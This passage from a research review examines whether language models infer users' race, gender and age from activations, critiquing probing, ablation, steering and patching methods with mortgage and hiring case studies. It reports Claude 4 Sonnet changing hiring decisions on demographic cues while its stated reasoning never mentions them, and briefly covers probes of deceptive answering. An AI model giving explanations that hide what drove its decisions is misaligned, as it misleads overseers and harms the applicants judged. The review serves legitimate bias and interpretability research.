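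A smaller test on GPT-OSS is easier to interpret, because first names are less relevant to sports than sports are to jobs. The test used ten names, and GPT-OSS suggested dance, hip-hop and Zumba about twice as often to users with female-sounding names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often to users with male-sounding names.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call their steering results causal, but in their discussion they describe the links between training data, internal representations and outputs as correlations that do not establish causation. It is safer to read the career results as correlations too.

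### When hobbies contradict a stated identity

*Reading Between the Prompts* also tests transfer, but over longer conversations and with probes that can output "no information". The researchers trained the probes only on introductions, such as "Hello, I'm a woman" or a plain "Hello". They then built 14,000 conversations in which a simulated user introduces themselves and asks six questions about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Most of the 404 stereotyped items came from a review of 141 social science articles. Miso soup, for example, was associated with Asian users and beer with men.

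The table shows how often the probe predicted each group at the end of conversations in which the user had not stated an identity. The first figure in each cell is for neutral items, such as bread or watching movies, and the second is for items stereotypically associated with that group.

| Group | Gemma 2 9B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | OLMo 2 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 7.4 → 98.8 | 0.0 → 24.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
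| Black | 28.1 → 87.0 | 0.0 → 13.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Hispanic | 0.0 → 89.0 | 0.0 → 53.8 | 0.0 → 5.4 |
| White | 7.9 → 26.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Women | 35.6 → 92.6 | 0.1 → 20.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Men | 60.6 → 71.9 | 0.3 → 10.9 | 1.5 → 10.5 |
| Children | 100.0 → 99.8 | 90.4 → 94.8 | 0.9 → 35.5 |

Stereotyped items clearly changed the probes' predictions for Gemma and Llama, but the probes were also often wrong on neutral conversations. On Gemma, they predicted "man" or "woman" in 96% of neutral conversations, about topics such as bread, when the right answer was "no information". They also predicted that nearly every user of Gemma and Llama was a child. The probes were trained only on introductions, and activations late in a conversation may differ from those for reasons unrelated to age or gender. The change in predictions between neutral and stereotyped conversations is therefore more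 informative than the predictions for either alone.

A probe can also miss a change that appears in the model's word probabilities. On OLMo, the probe never predicted "woman" after six questions about stereotypically female items. The study also compared words for each gender by surprisal, which is lower for words the model assigns a higher probability. Words for women had the lowest surprisal in 74% of these conversations, compared with 16% of the neutral ones.

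The models' answers don't fully match the probes' predictions either. When asked directly, "What is my race?", the models almost never named the stereotyped group. Indirect requests, such as one for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture, had more effect. After stereotypically Asian items, Llama wrote a story with Korean street food and K-pop. Llama named an Asian identity and no other in 26% of such answers, compared with 2% after neutral items. Gemma did so in only 0.2%, even though the probe predicted "Asian" almost every time. Part of this gap could come from the scoring, which was based on names of groups and would not count a story about the Lunar New Year.

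Stating an identity helped the probes predict it, but stereotyped items still changed some predictions. When users told Gemma that they were white and then asked about stereotypically Hispanic items, the probe predicted "white" in 36% of conversations and "Hispanic" in 59%. With neutral items, it had predicted "white" every time. Llama was more stable on race but less so on gender. After a woman asked about stereotypically male items, its probe predicted "woman" 55% of the time and "man" 39%. Gemma's indirect answers also named the stereotyped gender 8 to 20 percentage points more often after stereotyped items than after neutral ones.

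To correct the models, the researchers then multiplied the probe weights for the user's stated group by a constant and added them to the activations in ten layers. Words for that group then had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations, and the models mentioned the group more often. More mentions are a questionable goal, however, since a woman who asks about beer may not want her gender in the answer. When the constant was too large, the answer contained only the group's name.

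The researchers steered toward "no information" for users who had stated no identity, but this mostly failed. Answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The "no information" weights had learned to separate a plain greeting from an introduction, so adding them may make the activations more like those for a greeting without removing the effect of mentioning miso soup.

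### Do larger changes inside mean larger changes outside?

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared the two changes conversation by conversation. GPT-4o wrote pairs of dialogues on the same topics, one with cues to a race, gender or age and one without, and both ended with a request for five movies. For each of nine groups and five models, they measured how far the cues had moved the activations:

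change = length of (cued activation − neutral activation) / length of the activation for the request alone

They averaged this over the layers that activation patching had identified as most important for the effect. For cues associated with Black users, the change correlated at 0.72 to 0.85 with the increase in stereotyped movies. The study's highest correlation, 0.87, was between the change for Asian cues in Llama 3 and how different the recommended movies' plots were. Cues associated with white users had no significant effect on the recommendations in any model, and the probes in the previous study hardly responded to such cues either. Models may already treat users as white by default, as Tonneau and colleagues found when they asked Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 about users whose prompts gave no cue.

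These correlations use only the size of the change in activations, so they can't show that the activations moved toward a racial group. The more any two conversations differ, the more their activations and movies are likely to differ. Removing a direction is a stricter test. In Mistral 7B, removing the average change for gender cues lowered the share of gender-stereotyped movies by 17 percentage points and barely affected race-stereotyped ones. But across 18 settings, the targeted stereotypes fell significantly in seven, and the other attribute stayed unchanged in only three of those. Yan and colleagues also point out that a cue's subject matter can affect the movies. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa may get movies about Black families because of the holiday, even if the model doesn't represent the user as Black.

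### Probes on real conversations

Neplenbroek and colleagues used real conversations from PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset, whereas all the conversations discussed so far were written to contain cues. Their linear probes beat simple baselines only in some of the later layers. The best macro F1 scores were about 40 with all classes and about 70 with two balanced classes, where guessing gives about 50.

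These scores are low for a fairly easy test. The probes were trained on real conversations labelled with the participants' true attributes, so they didn't have to transfer from another kind of data. The balanced comparisons also left out many of the harder cases. For age in PRISM, for example, they compared people under 25 with people 55 or over. The probes did best on English proficiency, which affects how people write on any topic.

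Real conversations differ from synthetic ones mostly in the evidence they give about the user. A simulated user in *Reading Between the Prompts* mentions six stereotyped items in a row, while PRISM users ask how to pay off a credit card, why workplaces still have racism, or how to open a portal to another dimension. Tonneau and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 identified a user as Black 99% of the time when the prompt stated it, but less than 2% of the time when the only cue was a Black user's earlier conversation. Weeber and colleagues likewise found that highly explicit cues bias a model's responses more than implicit ones, and warned that the explicit cues may be unnatural.

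A probe's low score on users' true attributes doesn't prove that the model makes no guess, because the model may guess wrongly, as sometimes happened in Choi and colleagues' tests of their decoder. Applying probes trained on explicit statements to PRISM would be a good way to look for such guesses. If the probe often made confident predictions that were wrong about the person but matched the model's advice, the model would be stereotyping its users. If it mostly predicted "no information", the model would probably be inferring little. But the probe would first have to predict "no information" reliably in long neutral conversations, and the Gemma probe did not.

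### Advice that follows the topic

In Neplenbroek and colleagues' study, earlier conversations changed the advice that models gave, even though the models seemed to infer little about the users. The researchers placed each conversation before questions about salary, benefits, law, medicine and politics. They used regression to predict the answers from the user's attributes, the conversation's topic, and measures of its style and emotion. Topic was generally the best predictor. For Llama's salary advice after Community Alignment conversations, the full regression explained 78% of the variance. Recommended salaries tended to be higher after conversations about luxury travel and lower after those about budgets or job searches.

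A direct comparison gives a sense of scale. The table shows the average difference between the salaries that Gemma recommended to two PRISM users.

| | Same group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,678 | $1,681 |

A change of topic adds $173 to $184 to the difference, while a change of group adds $3 to $14.

Topic can still produce differences between groups, because people choose what to talk about. Younger PRISM users discussed job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations, even if the model never inferred their age. Women in PRISM talked more about recipes and travel, and men more about AI and sports, so a gender probe could also beat the baseline by detecting the topic, even if the model had not inferred the user's gender.

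Topic accounts for only part of the pattern, however. Adding it to the regressions reduced the already small influence of users' attributes by about 14%. The topic categories for PRISM were broad, and finer ones might explain more.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried telling Llama and Qwen to avoid bias based on user characteristics. The number of significant differences between groups fell from 13 to 1 for political questions, but stayed at 10 for benefits and 12 for salaries. The instruction is about who the user is, so it may not apply if salary advice depends on whether someone has been planning a luxury trip.

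## How to test whether a model uses what a probe reads

A probe may be able to read a user's gender from a model's activations even if the model's salary advice depends on the topic of the conversation and not on gender. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain information about gender. If changing that information changes the advice, the information can affect the advice. Showing that the model relies on it without intervention is harder, because an intervention can produce effects that would not otherwise occur.

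### A perfect gender signal with no effect

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. It receives one number, x, and computes three hidden values and an output:

hidden values = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first value + 2 × second value + 1 × third value = x

Suppose x is +1 for women and −1 for men, and the output moves a salary recommendation up or down.

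| Hidden value | Can a probe read gender from it? | Does the output change if someone alters it? | Does it affect the output in ordinary running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes, perfectly | No | No |
| Second | No, it is always 0 | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes, perfectly | Yes | Yes |

A probe that reads only the first value would identify every user's gender, even though that value does not affect the output. A probe trained on all three values with L2 regularization would weight the first and third equally, because it learns from the gender labels, not the network's output.

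Large models also contain information that cannot affect the next token they predict. A transformer chatbot predicts the next token using only the last layer's activation at the last token. A probe that averages the last layer's activations over all tokens, as Schröder and colleagues' probes did for Llama, therefore reads mostly activations that play no part in that prediction.

### Properties that the task made useless

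In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether training discards information that a task doesn't need, using networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They built a training set of about 70,000 sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgment. A comparison set of the same size had mixed tenses. They trained MLP probes with 200 hidden units to tell past from present tense in other sentences.

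For a network that averages its activations over the sentence, the probe was 82.8% accurate when the network was trained on the past-tense set and 82.9% when it was trained on the mixed set. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the information came from the pre-trained word vectors the networks started with. When they started with random vectors instead, probe accuracy was much lower, but still about the same for the past-tense set (63.1%) and the mixed set (63.8%).

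The automatic tense labels matched the probing labels only 89% of the time, so the past-tense set contained some errors. A second experiment avoided this problem. The task was to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but probes could still detect it well above chance. They were less accurate on smaller networks, which may have less room for irrelevant information.

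### Ablation

Ablation removes the information a probe found and measures how much worse the model then does its task. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to remove grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. As a control, it removed the same number of random directions.

The table shows the results when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

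| Property | Probe accuracy (majority baseline), % | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after removing the property, % | Word accuracy after removing random directions, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
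| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detected phrase boundaries well above the baseline, but removing that information from BERT's representations did not lower its accuracy at predicting words. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, the same removal lowered accuracy by about a point, so a finding of "not used" applies only to the conditions of the test. The control, which removes the same number of random directions, matters most for the 45 parts of speech, where removing any 585 directions would lower accuracy by almost 38 points.

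Damage can also be concentrated in a few cases. With the word hidden, removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. An audit that averages over all of a chatbot's answers could similarly miss an effect of gender that occurs only in career advice.

A second control checks whether the ablation removed anything besides the property. Elazar and colleagues gave BERT back the correct labels for the property and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations between words. INLP had removed 738 of 768 directions for those relations, so it had removed other information too.

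Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may rely on a correlated property even when the intended property alone would give perfect accuracy. In the following invented example, each activation has one value for gender and one for profession.

| Writer | Gender value | Profession value | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
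| Woman, nurse | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) |
| Woman, engineer | 3 | −1 | (2, −2) |
| Man, engineer | −1 | −1 | (0, 0) |
| Man, nurse | −3 | 1 | (−2, 2) |

A probe that uses only the gender value separates the women from the men, but two of the texts are only 1 unit from its boundary. A probe that weights gender and profession equally puts all four texts 1.41 units away. The proof concerns probes that maximize the distance from the boundary to the nearest text. Logistic regression also approaches such a probe on separable data if it trains long enough without regularization.

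Now suppose a second classifier predicts profession from the profession value alone, without using gender. Removing the probe's direction sets that value to 0 for two of the four writers, so the classifier can no longer predict their professions. An ablation study would wrongly suggest that it had used gender. Neither control would catch the mistake. In a model with thousands of dimensions, removing one random direction would do almost no damage. Giving back the gender labels and retraining the classifier would repair it, because a woman with a 0 must be a nurse and a man with a 0 must be an engineer. LEACE would avoid the error here, because women and men have the same average profession value.

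Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in real text. They used two tasks, detecting whether a tweet mentions another user, in tweets with gender labels, and classifying sentiment, in tweets with race labels. They trained each task classifier on people from a single group, so that it could not learn to use the attribute, and then applied INLP. Whenever the attribute was correlated with the task in the data used for INLP, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell below 60%. They recommend first testing any removal method on a classifier trained this way. If its accuracy falls, a similar fall in another classifier is little evidence that the other classifier used the attribute.

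Ablation can also miss information that the model uses. The model may have a second copy elsewhere, or later layers may reconstruct what the ablation removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. Linear erasure can leave the information encoded non-linearly, as in the travel example, so an unchanged output shows only that the model didn't need the linear signal at that layer.

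Changing an attribute to its opposite may work better than removing it. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) changed how BERT's activations represented the number of a sentence's subject (singular or plural), and measured the effect on BERT's choice of verb. They used separate probes, trained on other data in which the relevant properties were independent, to check whether each intervention had changed the subject's number completely and left other properties alone. Removing the number was far less reliable than changing it to its opposite, and no method was reliable in every layer. One likely reason removal did worse is that a subject is always singular or plural, so BERT rarely computes an activation that represents neither.

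### Steering

When researchers steer a model with a gender probe's direction, they need to at least compare the effect with that of random vectors of the same length and check that the model still writes coherent text.

The size of the vector is the main difficulty. If activations for women average +1 along a direction and those for men average −1, adding 20 produces activations unlike those for any real user. In the three-value network, the second value is always 0 on ordinary inputs, but adding 1 to it changes the output by 2. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls this a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output under an intervention. A strong steering effect can come entirely from such pathways.

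The best way to control the size of an intervention is to use values that the model itself has produced. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) gave Llama-2-7B people's names and asked it to complete their year of birth. They replaced one person's value along a probe's direction with another person's, then measured the squared error between the predicted decade and the second person's. The error was 13.7 with a probe trained without regularization, the same as with no intervention. It was 7.1 with a regularized probe and 6.4 with a direction that they had optimized for its effect on the output.

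Yet the unregularized probe fitted birth years best. Its squared error was 0.07, compared with 0.25 for the regularized probe and 1 for always guessing the average. The reason lies in the weight that a probe gives to each principal component of the activations:

weight = covariance with birth year / (variance of the component + λ/n)

Here n is the number of texts (8,000) and λ is the strength of regularization. Suppose one component has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with birth year. Another has a variance of 0.0001 and, by chance, a covariance of 0.00011. Without regularization, their weights are 0.25 and 1.1, so the noise gets more than four times the weight of the signal. With λ = 10,000, the value that worked best for Llama, the weights are 0.19 and 0.00009.

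The 0.07 was measured on the probe's training data, and with 4,096 weights and 8,000 texts, much of it is probably overfitting. But Emneby and colleagues found the same thing in a small transformer for which they could list every possible input up to eight tokens, so sampling noise could not explain it. The unregularized probe again decoded best, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the one they had optimized for its effect on the output. A gender probe with weak regularization could therefore be accurate but useless for steering, even if the model uses gender.

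Accurate decoding doesn't guarantee that a direction strongly affects the output in larger models either. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that relations between broader and narrower concepts were linearly decodable in all four models tested, but in Qwen3 14B the directions often had a weak effect on the predicted words.

Even if adding a "woman" vector of natural size changes the advice, that doesn't show that the model would have represented that user as a woman without the intervention.

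### Activation patching

Activation patching runs a model on two inputs and copies activations from one run into the other. One input might ask for salary advice for Emily and the other for Connor. If an activation carries the information that makes the advice differ, copying it from the Connor run into the Emily run should move the advice toward Connor's. But a full activation carries everything that differs between the two names, including associations with race and class as well as gender. As a control, researchers can patch between two women's names, which should have little effect if gender is what matters.

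To isolate gender, researchers can patch only along a probe's direction v, scaled to length 1:

new h = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

where h is the activation in the Emily run and h′ the one in the Connor run. Makelov and colleagues show that this can go wrong even though both values are natural. In the three-value network, take the direction that combines the first and second values equally. A man's hidden values are (−1, 0, −1). Patching in a woman's value along this direction gives (0, 1, −1), and the output changes from −1 to +1, exactly as for a woman. The patch seems to have found the network's representation of gender. In fact, it has used the first value, which has no effect, to switch on the second, which is otherwise always 0.

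Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John hands something over, the model should predict "Mary" as the recipient. They searched for directions that carry the order of the two names and patched them between sentences with opposite orders. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

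| What they patched | Hidden units of the MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| Only the direction they had found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that the relevant later components can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, patching one direction had a large effect, but patching the full activation didn't shift the output the intended way. Removing the part of the direction that later components can't read also eliminated most of the effect. It was even possible to find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, patching worked whether it used the whole direction, only the part that later components can read, or the full activation, so that direction probably carries the order of the names.

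Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion, a label that Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They calculate that in the three-value network, even the third value, which does carry the signal, fails the test of removing unreadable parts. If the input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5, the output should become 5, but after the removal it is only 1.8. They get 1.8 because they don't rescale the direction after the removal shortens it. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives the full 5. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, so the test can't distinguish it from the third value in a network with a single output.

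Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP patch changed GPT-2's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. They argue that several components usually share a signal, so a component that halves the preference is important even if it rarely reverses it. They also report a stronger version of the pattern for facts, where patching one direction often changed the answer.

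Comparing the effect of patching a direction with the effect of patching the whole component matters more than the disagreement over the label. If a direction seems to carry gender but patching the whole component has no effect, the component probably doesn't pass gender on when the model runs normally. Most probes for social attributes read the residual stream, where this problem is less likely because all of a layer's output passes through it.

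### Which of the probe's features matter?

A probe's direction as a whole can affect the output even if many of its parts do not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B under instructions to answer deceptively. They divided the probe's direction into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few of its 16,384 directions, called features.

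They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to small changes in each feature. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, although chance would give about two. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.10.

They then removed groups of features and counted how often the answer changed. Removing 16 features that were on both lists changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap was smaller when they ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%.

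Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the weak overlap does not show that the probe mostly reads information the model ignores. Tiwari and colleagues also chose 16 features by their actual contribution to the probe's score, which depends on how active each feature is as well as on its alignment. Removing these changed nearly as many answers, 17.6%. Removing the features to which the output was most sensitive changed only 5.4%, so ranking by sensitivity was also a poor guide to what the model uses. Part of the weak overlap therefore comes from comparing two imperfect lists.

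The study covers one layer of one model and no social attributes, but it is a good reason not to interpret a gender probe by listing the features with the largest weights. Such lists can also be unstable. Changing only the regularization strength of a logistic probe for the same task left as few as 4 of the top 30 features in common, while training accuracy stayed at 98% or higher.

### Influence where probes read little

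A model can also depend on activations from which a probe recovers little. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count black shapes on a grid. They ran it on an image with two shapes and on a copy with one shape removed, then copied the remaining shape's middle-layer activation from the first run into the second. The model's count rose from one to two, although linear probes could not yet read the count accurately from such activations.

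The pattern reversed in the last layers, where probes on the shapes' activations were more than 90% accurate but copying these activations had no effect. By then the model's answer depended on a separate summary token. Probes could also read the count from that token in the middle layers, before copying its activations had any effect. Huang and Chang report the same general pattern across 20 image pairs.

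The probes may have done poorly in the middle layers partly because they had only about 750 training images for activations with 768 values, and because the researchers didn't try non-linear probes. Copying a whole activation also transfers more than the count. In one test, copying a shape's activation from an image with three shapes into an image with one raised the count only to two, so the activation seems to have held partial information about the count. Even so, a layer where a gender probe fails may still contribute to the model treating women and men differently.

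### Are non-linear probes likelier to find unused information?

In principle, a large MLP probe can compute a prediction of gender that the model itself never computes. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) raises the related concern that more powerful interventions may remove a property more completely but also do more unintended damage.

These experiments don't settle whether non-linear probes find more unused information than linear ones. Linear probes do find some, including phrase boundaries in BERT and the count in the image model's last layers. Ravichander and colleagues found useless properties with MLPs, but larger MLPs were not necessarily better at detecting the random "c", so high capacity doesn't explain the result. They didn't compare these MLPs with a linear probe.

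Canby and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They changed BERT's activations either with linear probes or by following the gradient of an MLP probe. The MLP-based changes were more reliable in early and middle layers, and the linear ones in later layers. More reliable methods also had more effect on BERT's choice of verb. This suggests that a non-linear probe can find information that the model uses but a linear probe misses, at least for grammatical number in one older model. The study doesn't show how often a non-linear probe finds extra information that the model doesn't use.

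Researchers could test whether a model uses gender information that a linear probe misses by editing the model's activations until an MLP probe's prediction of gender switches, while holding the linear probe's score fixed and keeping the activations within their natural range. If the model's advice then changed more than it does after random edits of the same size, the model would be responding to something the linear probe had missed.

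## Race and gender signals in lending, hiring and writing tasks

Lending and hiring suit these tests because an applicant's race and gender should not affect the decision, and researchers can compare applications that differ only in those attributes. In a mortgage study from May 2026, a model approved Black and White applicants at almost the same rate, but adding a race-related vector to its activations turned nearly all the tested approvals into denials. The model may have a hidden bias, or the vector may just have been large enough to disrupt the decision.

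### Equal approvals, different activations

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 matched pairs of invented mortgage applications to Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 48 layers. Each application listed a name, credit score, income, loan amount, county and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value). The two applications in a pair differed only in the name, which came from a set of 15 names associated with Black Americans or 15 associated with White Americans. The model could answer only "A" for approve or "B" for deny.

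The model approved 409 of the 1,500 White-name applications (27.27%) and 407 of the 1,500 Black-name ones (27.13%). Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favoring the White-name applicant and 10 the Black-name applicant. A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.5 percentage points in favor of Black-name applicants to 0.7 in favor of White-name ones. The model approved more applications as credit scores rose, so it was not answering at random.

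Tripathy and Buckmann did not train a probe. At each layer, they compared the last token's activations within each pair and averaged the differences:

race vector = average of (Black-name activation − White-name activation)

The mean-difference vector, which also serves as the simplest linear probe, grew in length from near 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. The researchers interpret the growth as the model amplifying racial information and the fall as a final safeguard.

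The growth is less striking because the activations grow too. The vector was about 1% as large as a typical activation both at layer 24, where it starts to lengthen, and at layer 46, where it peaks. The fall may come from rescaling. Transformers rescale the last layer's activations before predicting a token, and the software library used in this study normally returns them after that step. Paired activations also became slightly less similar in the last layer, whereas they should have become more similar if the model were removing a racial difference.

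### Forty times the natural difference

To test whether the vector can affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added it to the activations at strengths from 5 to 40. They used 100 of the pairs, in which the model had approved 32 White-name applications. At strength 40 in layers 18 to 24, the vector turned almost all 32 approvals into denials. It had little effect in early or late layers.

A steering strength of 1 would move a White-name application by the average difference between the two sets of names. Changing the names themselves had almost no effect in the 1,500 pairs. The weakest steering in the study was five times that average difference, and at strength 40 the added vector is about 40% as large as the activation.

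Adding many units of a race vector can reverse a decision even if each unit has a tiny effect. Suppose the model's score for "approve" exceeds its score for "deny" by 2, and each unit of the vector lowers this margin by 0.06. Swapping the applicant's name, which is equivalent to adding one unit, lowers the margin to 1.94, so the model still approves the mortgage. Adding 40 units lowers the margin to −0.4, and the model denies the application.

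The steering worked mainly in one direction. Tripathy and Buckmann argue that if a model treated race symmetrically, the first two rows of this table would have similar reversal rates, as would the last two. But if the vector simply lowers the approval margin, as in the example, it should reverse decisions only in the first and last rows.

| Original decision | Steered toward | Expected if the vector lowers the margin | Result in Gemma |
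|---|---|---|---|
| White-name applicant approved | Black average | Denials | Almost all reversed |
| Black-name applicant approved | White average | No change | Few reversed |
| White-name applicant denied | Black average | No change | Few reversed |
| Black-name applicant denied | White average | Approvals | Few reversed |

Only the last row does not fit this prediction. The model denied most applications, many of which had low credit scores, and the margins may have been too wide for the vector to change those decisions. Comparing approvals and denials with equally narrow margins would show whether any asymmetry remains.

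As a placebo, Tripathy and Buckmann computed vectors from pairs of names associated with the same race. These vectors were much shorter and reversed far fewer approvals. But when both names in a pair are drawn at random from the same list, their differences largely cancel out in the average, so the placebo vectors were almost bound to be short. A shorter vector is a weaker intervention at the same nominal strength, and they do not report lengthening the placebo vectors to match the race vector.

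Vector length also complicates a test they call cross-layer steering. They took race vectors from layers 40 to 46, where steering had little effect, and added them at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 reversed every approval at a strength of only 10, which they take as evidence that the late layers contain a meaningful racial signal and not just noise. But that vector is much longer than layer 24's own, so adding it at the same strength changes the activations much more.

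The study was repeated on two other models, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both treated the two groups about equally, and in both the race vector grew across layers. In Qwen, steering worked in later layers and reversed decisions mainly for applicants with Black-associated names, the opposite of the result in Gemma. In Llama, steering did not reliably reverse decisions. Where it had an effect, the two permitted answers together often received less than half the probability, so the vector was disrupting the model's ability to answer.

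### A suppressed bias or a large push?

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model still associates race with creditworthiness but suppresses the effect on its decisions. Two results support this reading: the effect of the push depended on its direction, and the race vector had more effect than the placebo. Tripathy and Buckmann also report that adversarial prompting and fine-tuning could make the model's approvals racially unequal. They recommend that regulators test models' internal representations as well as their outputs.

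The intervention may instead have created the effect. A vector many times larger than any natural difference can activate parts of the network that names alone would not. The vector may also reflect more than race, since the two lists of names can differ in how common the names are, how the model splits them into tokens and which social class they suggest. Sparse autoencoders identified no race-related features in the four layers tested. The racial information may be spread over many features, as Tripathy and Buckmann suggest, but a mixture of small differences unrelated to race could give the same result.

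The small steering sample is not the main problem, because an effect this large would be visible in 32 applications. The size of the push is. The current evidence fits the second reading at least as well as the first, and three experiments could help decide between them:

- **Natural strength:** researchers could replace only an application's value along the race direction with the value from its matched pair, then measure the change in the approval margin. A consistent change would be evidence that the model uses the signal, even if it rarely reverses a decision.
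- **Equal lengths:** they could compare the race vector with random vectors and placebo vectors of the same length. If these also reversed most approvals, the result would say little about race.
- **A suppressing component:** if the model suppresses a racial bias, some part of it must counteract the signal. Disabling that part without adding any vector should open a gap in approvals.

The result may not generalize beyond this sample, because all 32 applications follow one template and use names from the same short list. Testing new names would be more informative than testing more applications with the old ones.

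### A hiring gap that appears without steering

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took 111 real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With short prompts, the four open models' interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than about 2 percentage points.

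The gap grew when the prompt named the employer and described its culture, or limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. With text from Meta's careers page, it rose from 2 to 11 points in Mistral Small 24B, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Gaps averaged over the four instructions reached 12 points, and some combinations of model, prompt and instruction reached 15. The gaps always favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. They persisted after the researchers removed the passages about diversity from Meta's text.

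The models' written reasoning did not reveal that demographic cues had affected their decisions. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when these cues changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender. Given the same résumé, it accepted a Black woman, citing her transferable technical skills, and rejected a White man, partly citing his government and military background.

To reduce the gaps, Karvonen and Marks computed mean differences for race and gender from a separate set of synthetic texts. They divided each value by how much it normally varies and scaled the result to length 1, giving a direction u. In the four open models, they then edited the activation of every token at every layer:

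new h = h − (u·h − b) u

The value b is halfway between the two groups' average values of u·h. After the edit, every activation has the value b along that direction, so a linear probe that uses only this direction can no longer distinguish the groups. The edit moves each group's average activation by half the distance between them, whereas the mortgage study's steering added many times the full difference.

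The edit usually reduced the gaps to under 1 point, and always to under 2.5. When the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, the unedited models favored candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The edit greatly reduced this gap too, even though the directions it removed came from texts that signaled race in other ways. This suggests that the models represent race similarly whether the clue is a name or a college.

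The edit also changed overall interview rates, which Karvonen and Marks attribute mainly to the correction of bias. That explanation doesn't fit Gemma 3 12B, whose overall rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Closing a 12-point gap between two groups of equal size by moving both to a rate in between could change the overall rate by at most 6 points, so the edit must have changed decisions in some other way as well. The same model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.2% to 69.5%, while the other three models lost about 1 point or less.

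Even so, this is stronger evidence than the mortgage result that models use racial information, because there was a gap before the intervention and directions from unrelated texts nearly eliminated it. The edited models still accepted between 33% and 87% of candidates, so the gaps did not close because the models were accepting or rejecting everyone. Comparing the edit with one that used random directions would show how much of the improvement is specific to race and gender. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the gaps may differ in size in current models.

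The hiring study also makes the mortgage result harder to interpret, because both studies tested Gemma 3 12B. The mortgage applications were short forms, much like the simple hiring prompts that produced almost no gap. With realistic hiring prompts, the model favored Black candidates, whereas steering it toward the Black average made it deny mortgages. The two tasks may involve different associations, but the hiring result does not suggest that the mortgage steering exposed a general bias against Black applicants.

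### The sign-off name and the style of the request

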